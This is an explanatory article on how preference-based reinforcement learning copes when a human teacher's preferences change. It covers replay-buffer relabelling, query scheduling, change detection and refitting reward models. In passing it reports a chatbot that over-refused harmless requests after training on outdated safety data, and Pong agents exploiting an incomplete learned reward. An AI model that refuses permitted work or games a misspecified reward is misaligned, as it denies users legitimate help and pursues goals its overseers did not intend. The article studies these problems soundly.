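# Tracking changing human preferences during reinforcement learning by re-querying feedback and relabelling replay buffers

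## How an agent learns from comparisons while it trains, and what a change of preference is

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way of training an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot, without writing down in advance what counts as good behaviour. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, compares two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network turns many such verdicts into a numerical reward, and the agent trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list two neighbouring approaches, which derive the reward from demonstrations or from goal states that somebody specifies. Comparisons suit tasks that a person can judge but can't perform or describe. (Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot.)

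The agent trains on this reward while the teacher is still answering, sometimes over several hours. During that time, the teacher may start to care less about speed and more about preserving the battery. The earlier answers, and much of what the training computed from them, then reflect the teacher's old preference. To find where this outdated information remains, we need to know the parts of the training loop.

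### Reinforcement learning with a replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a next state. These four items make up a transition. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so training slightly favours the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. At γ = 0.99, the factors γ^k add up to 100, so an action's value depends on roughly the next hundred rewards.

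Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, is a widely used algorithm for finding such a policy. It trains two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. For each transition the critic's estimate moves towards a target:

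target for Q(s, a) = r + γ V(s′)

Here r is the reward in the transition and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state s′, computed with a slowly updated copy of the critic so that the target doesn't shift at every update. The critic's loss is the squared gap between estimate and target. The actor, in turn, shifts probability towards actions to which the critic gives high values. (In practice there are two critics, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate, since value estimates of this kind tend to run too high.)

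"Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the objective. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, multiplied by a number called the temperature. The agent therefore keeps trying different actions when several look about equally good. The bonus also makes the scale of learned rewards matter. In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but here it makes the bonus smaller relative to the reward, so the best policy becomes less random. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust the temperature automatically, partly for this reason.

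Every transition goes into a replay buffer, and each training step draws a random batch from it. The usual buffer is a sliding window in which new transitions replace the oldest ones (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, 2026). Most of the batch comes from earlier versions of the policy, and learning from such transitions is called off-policy learning. It works because the critic's target needs only the transition, whatever policy produced it. Reusing old transitions greatly reduces the amount of new experience needed. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a real four-legged robot to walk with 160,000 steps of experience, about two hours of running, whereas on-policy algorithms need fresh experience for nearly every update.

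A change of preference also first causes trouble in the buffer. The state, action and next state in a stored transition record what happened, so they stay true when the teacher's preferences change. The reward can become outdated, because in preference-based learning it was computed by an earlier reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought learning from comparisons to deep networks, in the form that most later work follows. A segment is a short stretch of the agent's states and actions, one to two seconds long in their experiments. A query puts two segments to the teacher. The answer is the teacher's verdict: the first, the second, or a tie. (If the teacher can't compare the two, the query is thrown away.)

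The reward model is a network that assigns a reward to each state and action. Write R(A) for the sum of these rewards over segment A. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, gives the chance that the teacher prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference in their summed rewards. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

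Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until these predicted chances match the answers. Let y be 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if B, and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one answer is

loss = −[ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ]

and training lowers its average over the stored answers. If the model gives A a 95% chance and the teacher picks A, the loss is 0.05. If the teacher picks B, it is 3.0. Confident misses therefore pull hardest on the network. The recipe has barely moved since: *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same summed rewards, the same formula and the same loss.

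Two of Christiano and colleagues' refinements are also relevant when preferences change. They assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine where zero lies, since adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction. The absolute numbers from a reward model therefore mean little, and they can differ between two fits that rank every segment the same way.

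### The order of operations

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, joined this kind of reward learning to soft actor-critic. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. **Explore.** Before the first query, the agent trains on a substitute reward for reaching states far from those already in the buffer. Otherwise the first clips would show little but random twitching, and the teacher would have nothing to judge.
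2. **Query.** At a feedback session the program picks a batch of segment pairs from the agent's experience, and the teacher answers them.
3. **Fit.** The reward model trains on all answers so far, old and new.
4. **Relabel.** The program recomputes every reward in the replay buffer with the updated reward model.
5. **Train.** The agent acts, stores new transitions with rewards from the current model, and updates critic and actor on random batches. After a set number of iterations the loop returns to step 2.

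Christiano and colleagues ran querying, fitting and training in parallel, using on-policy algorithms, so they had no old rewards to recompute. They needed 900 queries to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Lee and colleagues, with their later design, needed 50, though the two runs differ in several ways besides the buffer. In both cases the researchers answered the queries themselves.

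Most experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries using a true reward hidden from the agent. The experimenter can then easily run hundreds of feedback sessions and measure how much true reward the agent ends up collecting. Because a script can be an unrealistically good teacher, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines six different ones. The "oracle" always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. Each of the others differs from it in one way: one answers with Bradley–Terry randomness, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips queries in which both segments are poor, one declares a tie when the totals are close, and one gives more weight to the end of the clip. All six judge by a reward that stays the same from the first query to the last, so none can simulate a change of preference without modification.

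### Trade-off weights and what it means for them to change

That ingredient comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a linear utility as a weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights that add up to 1. Applied to single steps, this makes the teacher's utility

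u(s, a) = w · r(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + …

where r lists the rewards for the separate objectives and w holds the trade-off weights. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, describe their teachers in just this way. Their agent never sees the rewards r or the utility u and has to estimate them from the answers, though the main version of the algorithm receives each teacher's weights as an input.

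Suppose a walking robot has two objectives, speed and energy saving. Its teacher at first cares mostly about speed, with weights (0.8, 0.2), and later mostly about saving energy, with weights (0.2, 0.8). The robot has produced four segments, with the made-up scores below.

| Segment | Speed | Energy saving | Utility at (0.8, 0.2) | Utility at (0.5, 0.5) | Utility at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
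| Sprint | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Trot | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Amble | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Stumble | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the sprint to the amble 86% of the time under the first weights and 14% of the time under the second. Comparisons with the stumble still favour the same behaviour, because the stumble is no better than the others on either objective. So a change of weights makes some old answers wrong and leaves others correct. In the table, the preference reverses for three of the six possible pairs.

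A change of preference is a change in w while the objectives and the environment stay the same. The training step at which it happens is the changepoint. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) likewise distinguishes a drifting preference, which alters what is desirable, from a drifting environment, which alters what happens when the agent acts. If the robot's motor wears out, its old transitions no longer show correctly what its actions do. Only the rewards in those transitions are wrong if its teacher instead starts to prefer more economical movement.

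This definition is narrower than what people usually mean by changing their minds. People don't hold explicit weights, and their utility need not be linear. For example, a teacher who only needs the battery to last until evening gains nothing from energy saved beyond that. A teacher might also begin to care about something that was never on the list, such as noise. The linear form is popular because experimenters can change the preference by adjusting the weights, and can measure results against a known true utility.

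Experimenters change the preference weights either abruptly or gradually. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) did both in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent received the current weights directly and so needed no comparisons. Their motivating example is a rise in fuel costs, after which a shorter journey may no longer justify the fuel. In a simulated mining task, they either drew new weights every 50,000 steps or moved the weights linearly to a random target over ten episodes, then picked another target. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised summaries of product reviews, also moves a simulated user's weights linearly, from a start value to an end value over a fixed window. The system's estimate lagged behind the true weights because feedback arrives only after each interaction. Bui and Huynh instead blend the current weights with a newly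 drawn set at each step, so the preference keeps shifting with no fixed target.

An agent has to adapt differently to abrupt and gradual changes. With the scores above, the sprint is the best gait when speed has more than two thirds of the weight, the amble when it has less than one third, and the trot in between. If the weights change abruptly from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the best gait switches directly from the sprint to the amble. If they change gradually, the trot is best for a long stretch, and an agent that lags may still be improving its trot when the teacher already prefers the amble.

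Which kind of change is more realistic is debatable. *PEARL* (2026) reverses users' rewards instantly in its main experiments to isolate the mechanism, and adds a test in which the preferences of 75% of the users shift over three rounds of training and then stay fixed for seven. It leaves out endless drift as unrealistic, on the grounds that people settle after a transition. That is plausible for a person's tastes, but it is a poor description of weights that represent prices, one of the cases Hayes and colleagues have in mind, because fuel prices do not settle.

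### What can pass for a change of preference

The agent has only a growing pile of answers, and several other things can make those answers look as though the teacher had changed.

Random mistakes are the most common. Even before the change, the robot's teacher picks the amble over the sprint 14% of the time, so one such answer is only weak evidence of a change. It is about six times as likely under the new weights as under the old, and three in a row, if they are independent, are about 220 times as likely. Random mistakes average out with more queries because the underlying ordering stays the same, while a change shifts the answers to particular pairs persistently in one direction. These ratios overstate how easily an agent could detect a change, because they assume that someone knows both candidate sets of weights and has a pair on which they clearly disagree. The agent knows neither set.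 Mistakes can also harm learning when preferences stay the same. In the *B-Pref* experiments of Lee and colleagues, the algorithms often performed poorly with the teachers who could give wrong answers, although the true reward never changed.

When teachers disagree, asking more queries does not remove the disagreement from their pooled answers. If one teacher has weights (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.2, 0.8), the pooled preference between sprint and amble stays at 50–50 however many answers are collected. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to such a pool converges, even with unlimited data, to a Borda-rule aggregate, which roughly ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives across the whole population. That ranking may not match any individual teacher's, and Adikari and colleagues found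 that agents trained on pooled answers from opposed teachers barely improved. In principle, disagreement between teachers is easy to distinguish from a change in one teacher's preferences, because disagreement varies with who answered and change varies with when, but in practice this requires a record of who answered. Without that record, if a contractor who prefers sprinting works the morning and one who prefers ambling works the afternoon, their answers look exactly like those of one teacher who changed at noon.

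Finally, a correction in the reward model can look like a change of preference. Early in training, the model has few answers to learn from and may rank the trot below the stumble. A hundred answers later, it ranks them correctly. The learned reward has reversed sharply, although the teacher's preference has stayed the same. Repeating old queries helps distinguish the two cases, because a teacher whose preference hasn't changed will give the same answers, apart from occasional mistakes.

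### Why the learned reward moves under a constant teacher

This last case happens in every run, and growing data is only part of the cause. As the policy improves, the agent reaches states that no earlier segment contained, and the reward model has to extrapolate there until the teacher has judged some clips from them. Christiano and colleagues tested training without those later clips by collecting all the queries at the start and keeping the scripted teacher's reward fixed. In the video game Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had optimised that part. Querying therefore has to continue through training even if the teacher never changes, and each new batch of answers changes the learned reward again.

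Papers in this field call the learned reward "non-stationary", which can be mistaken for a change in the teacher's preferences. In both *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref*, the word means that the reward model changes as training updates it, while the teacher's true reward stays constant. Christiano and colleagues handled this by choosing on-policy algorithms, which keep no old rewards. Lee and colleagues wanted to reuse past experience from a replay buffer, so they introduced relabelling to keep the critic from training on a mixture of rewards from successive reward models. Relabelling clearly improved performance on a four-legged walking task.

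Relabelling can also help an agent follow a teacher whose preference has changed, but this is harder. With a constant teacher, every stored answer is still evidence about the reward the agent should pursue, and the newest reward model will usually estimate that reward better than the old values in the buffer do. After a changepoint, the stored rewards may be excellent estimates of a utility the teacher has since dropped, and the reward model used to replace them has learned mostly from outdated answers. If the program relabels the robot's buffer one step after the teacher switches from preferring speed to saving energy, the new labels will still reflect the preference for speed. Relabelling can bring the new preference into the buffer only after the reward model has learned it from the teacher's answers to new queries.

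## Asking the teacher again: when, how often and about what

A change in the teacher's preferences doesn't change the environment, so the agent can't observe it directly. The new preferences first affect training through the teacher's next answers. If a robot has learned to sprint and the teacher now wants it to save energy, but it no longer gets answers, it will keep sprinting, and further training will only improve its sprinting.

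Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove a version of this for an assistant that serves one user over T rounds. The assistant picks one action per round, and its loss is the number of wrong actions. The user's preference switches at most K times. The assistant's stored notes seem to settle every choice, so it never asks before acting. If it also does not use feedback after acting, its expected loss grows linearly with T. If it updates after its first error following each switch, it makes at most K mistakes.

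The proof of the linear loss needs only two actions and one switch. Action 0 is right before round τ and action 1 is right from τ onwards, and τ is equally likely to be any round from 1 to T. The assistant observes exactly the same things whatever τ is, so its choices can't depend on τ. If it picks action 1 in round t, it is wrong whenever the switch is still to come, which has probability (T − t)/T. If it picks action 0, it is wrong whenever the switch has already happened, which has probability t/T. Its chance of error in round t is therefore at least the smaller of the two, and over all rounds

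expected loss ≥ (1/T) Σ min(t, T − t) ≈ T/4

The best plan without feedback is to switch to action 1 halfway through, which still gets a quarter of the rounds wrong (25 of 100, or 2,500 of 10,000). An assistant that uses feedback makes one mistake in either case.

That single mistake depends on a strong assumption, namely that feedback after an error reveals the right action. An answer in preference-based reinforcement learning does much less. It ranks two segments, it may be a slip, and it has to work its way through a reward model and a critic before the policy changes. The bound of K mistakes doesn't carry over to a robot learning to walk. The linear loss does carry over, because its proof uses nothing but the absence of information. (There is a wrinkle in the paper's use of "unambiguous". An assistant that knew τ to be uniformly random would compute an even chance of error around the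 middle round, and by the paper's own definition that round is ambiguous. It makes more sense to read the result as one about an assistant that doesn't allow for a switch.)

### Do people's answers really change?

People's feedback does shift while an agent trains. It is harder to establish that their preferences shift with it.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed recordings of 50 people who watched agents learn three simple video games. Each person scored the agent continuously, from negative to positive, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen mapped the clips so that similar ones were close together, and most people's scores had no clear relation to where the clips fell on the map. For one participant, they also picked out clips that looked almost identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and the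 scores differed widely. This inconsistency was weakest in bowling, where the picture hardly changes.

They attribute the varying scores for similar behaviour to rising standards. Early on, a person rewards the agent for exploring at all, but later penalises the same wandering because the agent should be heading for the treasure by then. This is plausible, but the plots show only that the scores vary. Rising standards would lower the scores over time, whereas lapses of attention would scatter them in both directions, and the plots don't separate the two.

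Their remedy is to compare only nearby moments. The program takes ten consecutive scores, spanning five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons, each favouring the moment with the higher score. Scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. A reward model trained on these comparisons then guides the agent after the person has left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the reward model beat one trained directly on the raw scores in all three games, and removing the five-second window made the results worse. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw-score model in the treasure hunt.

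Comparing scores within a window corrects for a change in the teacher's strictness, but not for a change in how the teacher trades one goal against another. If the teacher begins to score everything 0.3 lower, both scores in a window drop together and the comparison comes out the same. Ordinary queries already have this benefit, since the teacher judges both segments at one sitting. But if the teacher stops caring about speed, comparisons from before and after the change contradict each other, and all of them end up in the same training set.

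*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a cleaner experiment on the same effect. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and were told that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. The dog behaved that way for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the same safe detour, and the participants scored its first step on a slider from −50 to 50. The mean score was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The feedback changed sign even though the goal and the step were the same, because the participants were scoring improvement over the dog's earlier behaviour.

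In reinforcement learning, the natural measure of improvement is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that state. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges. Because the advantage depends on the agent's current behaviour, this kind of feedback can shift even when the teacher's preferences haven't. Comparisons remove much of this dependence. If a teacher compares two actions from the same state by their advantage, V(s) cancels and the verdict depends only on the difference in Q. But two segments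 usually start from different states, and Q itself depends on how the agent will behave afterwards, so a program that treats every shift in feedback as a change in preference weights will still raise false alarms.

The clearest documented case of a change in what the teacher wants comes from a company rewriting its guidelines. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI periodically retrains a chatbot to follow an updated specification of which requests it should refuse and how. They write that human safety data can become outdated as these guidelines change. One of their reward models had learned from such data, and the chatbot trained on it refused too many harmless requests. Adding a reward computed from explicit, current rules reduced these refusals by 10% and also made the chatbot safer.

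It is unclear how much of the trouble came from the age of the data, since another of their chatbots, trained on answers from people who knew the current guidelines, also refused about 15% of harmless requests in a human evaluation. But the case shows that a teacher can change on purpose and on a known date. Nobody then has to detect the change, and the difficulty is getting new answers. Mu and colleagues could refit the weights of their rules in a couple of minutes on a laptop, while correcting human data could mean throwing some away or spending a long time collecting it again.

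### When to ask

A feedback schedule is defined by the number of training steps between feedback sessions, the number of queries per session, and the total query budget. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues used the settings below for two simulated walking robots and for robot-arm tasks. The last two columns are calculated from these settings.

| Task | Steps between sessions | Queries per session | Total budget | Budget runs out near step | Average wait after a change |
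|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 20,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 steps |
| Quadruped (four legs) | 30,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 steps |
| Robot arm | 5,000 | 50 or 100 | 10,000 or 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 steps |

If the teacher's preferences change at a random time between two feedback sessions, the teacher must wait half an interval on average, and a full interval at most, to express the change. Until then, the program computes rewards for new transitions with the old reward model and trains the critic and actor on them.

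Once the feedback budget is used up, the program never queries the teacher again. If the preferences of the two-legged robot's teacher change at step 210,000, the teacher has no way to tell the program, although training may run for much longer. This is harmless if the teacher's preferences stay constant, because by then the reward model is about as good as it will get. Even so, progress can stall after the last feedback session, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) saw on some complex tasks when they trained agents on similar budgets in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

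Many schedules also place most queries early in training. According to Lee and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues reduced the number of queries roughly in proportion to T/(t + T), where t is the current training step and T is a fixed number of steps. The rate halves by step T and falls to a tenth of its initial value by step 9T. This is sensible when the teacher's preferences are constant, because answers stay correct and earlier ones improve more of the training. But if the preferences change, earlier answers may no longer be correct, and a program that has already used nearly all its queries has few left to learn the new preference.

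Suppose the program spreads 1,000 queries over ten sessions, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the teacher changes at step 150,000. A uniform schedule has 300 queries left for the three remaining sessions. A decaying schedule of the shape above, starting with twice as many queries per session as the uniform one, has about 175 left. Lee and colleagues also tried a schedule that starts with half as many as the uniform one and rises steadily, which would have about 415 left under the same assumptions.

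With a constant scripted teacher, Lee and colleagues found no big gain from either the decaying or the rising schedule in most tasks. Holding questions back in case the teacher changes therefore does little harm if the teacher stays constant. Their experiments did not measure how much holding questions back helps when the teacher does change.

Smaller, more frequent sessions shorten the wait without adding queries. Ten queries every 2,000 steps require as many answers as 100 every 20,000, but cut the average wait from 10,000 steps to 1,000. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per query, so a session of ten takes less than a minute. However, the teacher has to be available ten times as often, and the program has to refit the reward model and relabel the buffer after each session.

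### What to ask about

Lee and colleagues compared several methods of choosing queries. Uniform sampling picks pairs of segments at random from everything the agent has done. The other methods start with a larger random pool of pairs and keep only some of them. Ensemble disagreement needs several reward models (three in *B-Pref*) with different random starting parameters, and keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Entropy sampling needs one reward model and keeps the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50. Coverage sampling keeps pairs that are as unlike each other as possible.

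On the four-legged robot, choosing queries by disagreement or entropy gave the best results, and choosing them by coverage did no better than picking at random. However, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks.

Both uncertainty rules select pairs that the old answers left uncertain. After a changepoint, the agent most needs to ask about pairs that the old answers settled in a way that is now wrong. In the walking robot example, a reward model fitted perfectly to the old weights (0.8, 0.2) gives the sprint a 60% chance of being preferred to the trot and an 86% chance of being preferred to the amble. Entropy sampling therefore ranks the sprint-trot query above the sprint-amble query. Both preferences reverse under the new weights (0.2, 0.8), so either query can reveal the change, but the sprint-trot query is less informative.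 The teacher is only twice as likely to choose the trot under the new weights as under the old, but six times as likely to choose the amble. Measured by the average logarithm of this ratio, the sprint-amble query provides nearly four times as much evidence.

Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness for a slightly different reason. The reward models all learned from the same stale answers, so they agree most closely where those answers were most plentiful and consistent. Their disagreement measures how well the old answers determine the reward, not whether those answers still hold.

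An agent that asks only when it is unsure can stop asking altogether, unlike one with a fixed number of queries per session. Liang and colleagues saw this happen when they had language-model agents record each user's preferences in a written memory, then replaced the users with ones who wanted different things. Other language models played the users, partly with fixed rules in the shopping task. One agent could ask questions before acting but received no correction afterwards. It rarely asked, because its memory seemed to settle every choice, even though it was systematically wrong. In household tasks it later succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory and 68.3% for one that received corrections only after acting. The harm was smaller in online shopping, where it succeeded 56.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% without memory and 66.9% with corrections.

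These agents differ greatly from systems with a reward model and a replay buffer, but the mechanism is general. Uncertainty estimated from old data doesn't rise when changes in the world make that data wrong. Some queries therefore have to cover pairs on which the model is confident, and random sampling is the simplest way to include them.

Hu and colleagues argue that queries should instead be about what the agent is doing now. They noticed that the segments chosen by the usual rules often come from behaviour the current policy no longer produces. An answer about such a segment may make the reward model more accurate overall without helping the current policy improve. They call this query-policy misalignment, and address it by drawing queries at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten.

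They pair this with hybrid replay, in which half of each training batch comes from those recent trajectories and half from the entire buffer. The critic then gets more practice in the region where the reward model has just received new answers. A simple bound motivates both changes. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let α be the critic's average error there when we take the learned reward as given. The error in the estimated values, again averaged over what the policy visits, is then at most

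ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε + α, so a small reward error on the agent's own path can do a lot of damage, while errors elsewhere don't affect the bound.

With 100 answers on the two-legged walking task, the full method reached an average score of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. Part of the gain comes from a third component, which cuts each answered pair into many shorter pairs. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation above 130 for both methods, and the lead was small on some robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door (84% success against 80%). When Hu and colleagues went back to drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, performance on the walking and running tasks fell.

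These results were all obtained with a constant teacher. When the teacher's preferences change, asking about recent behaviour provides feedback that the current policy can use. If the robot sprints all day, the teacher can still pick the more economical of two sprints, and the policy can move in that direction. But ten trajectories from a well-trained sprinter contain no ambling. The only examples of ambling are in the old part of the buffer, from when the robot was still exploring, and a single query drawn from there could reveal that the teacher's ranking of whole gaits has reversed. Hu and colleagues also warn that a very small set of recent trajectories yields pairs too similar to be informative. Their finding that older segments waste queries may well not hold after a changepoint, which their experiments don't test.

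### How many answers it takes to notice

A program can watch for a change by predicting each new answer before it uses the answer for training. Suppose that, as long as the teacher is constant, the reward model predicts 90% of fresh answers correctly. It should then match about 45 of 50, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.1. Now the teacher changes, and the preference reverses for a fifth of the pairs. The model still matches 90% of the answers on the other pairs but only 10% on the reversed ones:

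0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

That is 37 matches out of 50, nearly four standard deviations below 45. A constant teacher would give 37 or fewer matches in about one session in a thousand.

Ten queries are too few to tell reliably whether the teacher's preferences have changed. A change lowers the expected number of matches from 9 to 7.4, but seven or fewer matches occur in only half of the sessions after a change, and in 7% of sessions without one. Hu and colleagues used ten queries per session in their runs on the two-legged robot, so a program in that setting would have to pool several sessions to detect a change. The table gives two more cases.

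| Queries | Matches with a constant teacher | Pairs that reverse | Expected matches, before and after | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 20% | 45 and 37 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 9 and 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 45 and 43 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 60% | 20% | 30 and 28 | 0.6 |

The last row shows what an uncertainty rule might produce. Because the rule chooses close calls, the model's match rate is only 60% even when nothing has changed, which makes a real change harder to detect. Reaching the same gap of 3.8 standard deviations would take more than 2,000 queries. This slightly understates the rule's usefulness, because close calls are also the first to flip when the weights move slightly. But even if half of them flip, the expected matches only fall from 30 to 25, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations.

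The match rate can also drop when the teacher's preferences haven't changed, because the reward model predicts less well in states that the policy has only just reached. This affects queries about recent behaviour most. A safer check is to use a few queries per session on random pairs from the older part of the buffer, where the model used to do well, or to repeat some old queries. New behaviour can't explain a drop in the match rate on these queries.

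Such checks use up queries and time. If a program sets aside ten of its 50 queries per session in the *B-Pref* walking setup, it needs five sessions to collect 50 check answers. Those sessions take 100,000 steps, half of the period in which the program queries the teacher.

A gradual change is even harder to catch. Suppose the share of reversed pairs grows by two percentage points per session, reaching a fifth after ten sessions, and the program uses all 50 queries in each session as checks. After the first session, the expected number of matches is about 44 instead of 45, a difference nobody would notice. Over the first five sessions, the expected total is 213 instead of 225, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations, but by then half of the reversals have already happened.

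## Refitting the reward model when old and new answers conflict

When the teacher's preference changes, PEBBLE fits its reward model to all the answers, old and new. Two nearly identical pairs of segments can then have opposite answers, and the model's prediction falls somewhere between them.

### What a pooled fit learns

Suppose segment A used to be worth 3 more than segment B to the teacher and is now worth 3 less. The store holds 1,000 answers on this pair from before the change and 100 from after it. A Bradley–Terry teacher picks A in 95.3% of the old answers and in 4.7% of the new ones. If the reward model can set the difference between A and B freely, its loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the overall share of answers for A:

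(1,000 × 0.953 + 100 × 0.047) / 1,100 = 0.870

An 87% chance corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.870 / 0.130) ≈ +1.9. The model still ranks A well above B, even though the teacher has just chosen B about 95 times out of 100. The new answers have only made the prediction less confident, as a higher rate of mistakes would.

No teacher would answer the same pair 1,100 times. In a real run nearly every pair is new, and the network generalises from one to another, so the arithmetic applies roughly to groups of similar pairs. It indicates which remedies work faster but poorly predicts how many sessions a particular robot will need.

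Pooling can also produce a preference that the teacher never had. Take the walking robot from before, whose teacher moves from weights (0.8, 0.2) on speed and energy saving to (0.2, 0.8). Fit a reward model with only two adjustable numbers, one weight per objective, to equal numbers of answers on all six pairs of gaits. After ten old sessions, the trot overtakes the sprint in the third new session, but the amble overtakes the trot only around the 35th. In between, the model favours a gait that was the teacher's second choice before the change and is still the second choice after it. (That isn't a disaster here, since the new teacher values the trot almost as highly as the amble.)

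### Discarding, windows, discounts and asking again

The most drastic remedy is to discard all old answers as soon as the program detects a change. A sliding window works without detecting changes, because the program fits the reward model only to the last few sessions and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. Exponential discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its loss by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each session that has passed since. With d = 0.9, an answer from ten sessions ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

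The program can also ask the teacher about old pairs again and overwrite the earlier answers. Each repeated query then replaces an old answer with a new one, so the balance between old and new answers shifts twice as fast as when the program only adds new answers.

The table follows the pair A and B after ten old sessions of 100 answers each. The fitted difference started at +3 and should now be −3. The calculation for discarding assumes that the program detects the change at once.

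| Remedy | After 1 new session | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | New answers outweigh old from session | Long-run effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 11 | keeps growing |
| Ask again and overwrite | +1.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 6 | 10 sessions |
| Discount of 0.9 per session | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 5 | 19 sessions |
| Window of five sessions | +1.2 | −0.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3 | 5 sessions |
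| Discard at the change | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 1 | all since the last change |

The last column shows the price. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision, and it equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a discount that has been running for a long time, this works out as

effective sample = (1 + d) / (1 − d)

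which is 19 sessions at d = 0.9 and 199 at d = 0.99. A teacher who never changes would make the learner with a five-session window pay for its caution at every refit, because random mistakes average out over five sessions and never over more.

The table's comparison favours the window, because a discount of 0.9 keeps almost four times as much data in the long run. A discount of two thirds has the same effective sample as the five-session window, and the new answers outweigh the old from the second session, instead of the third with the window. But discounting never completely removes the old answers, and even a small share of contrary answers pulls a confident prediction a long way back towards zero. After five new sessions, the window contains no old answers and its fit reaches −3, while the fit with a discount of two thirds is at −1.6. With a discount of 0.9, the fit has only reached −2.0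 after twenty new sessions.

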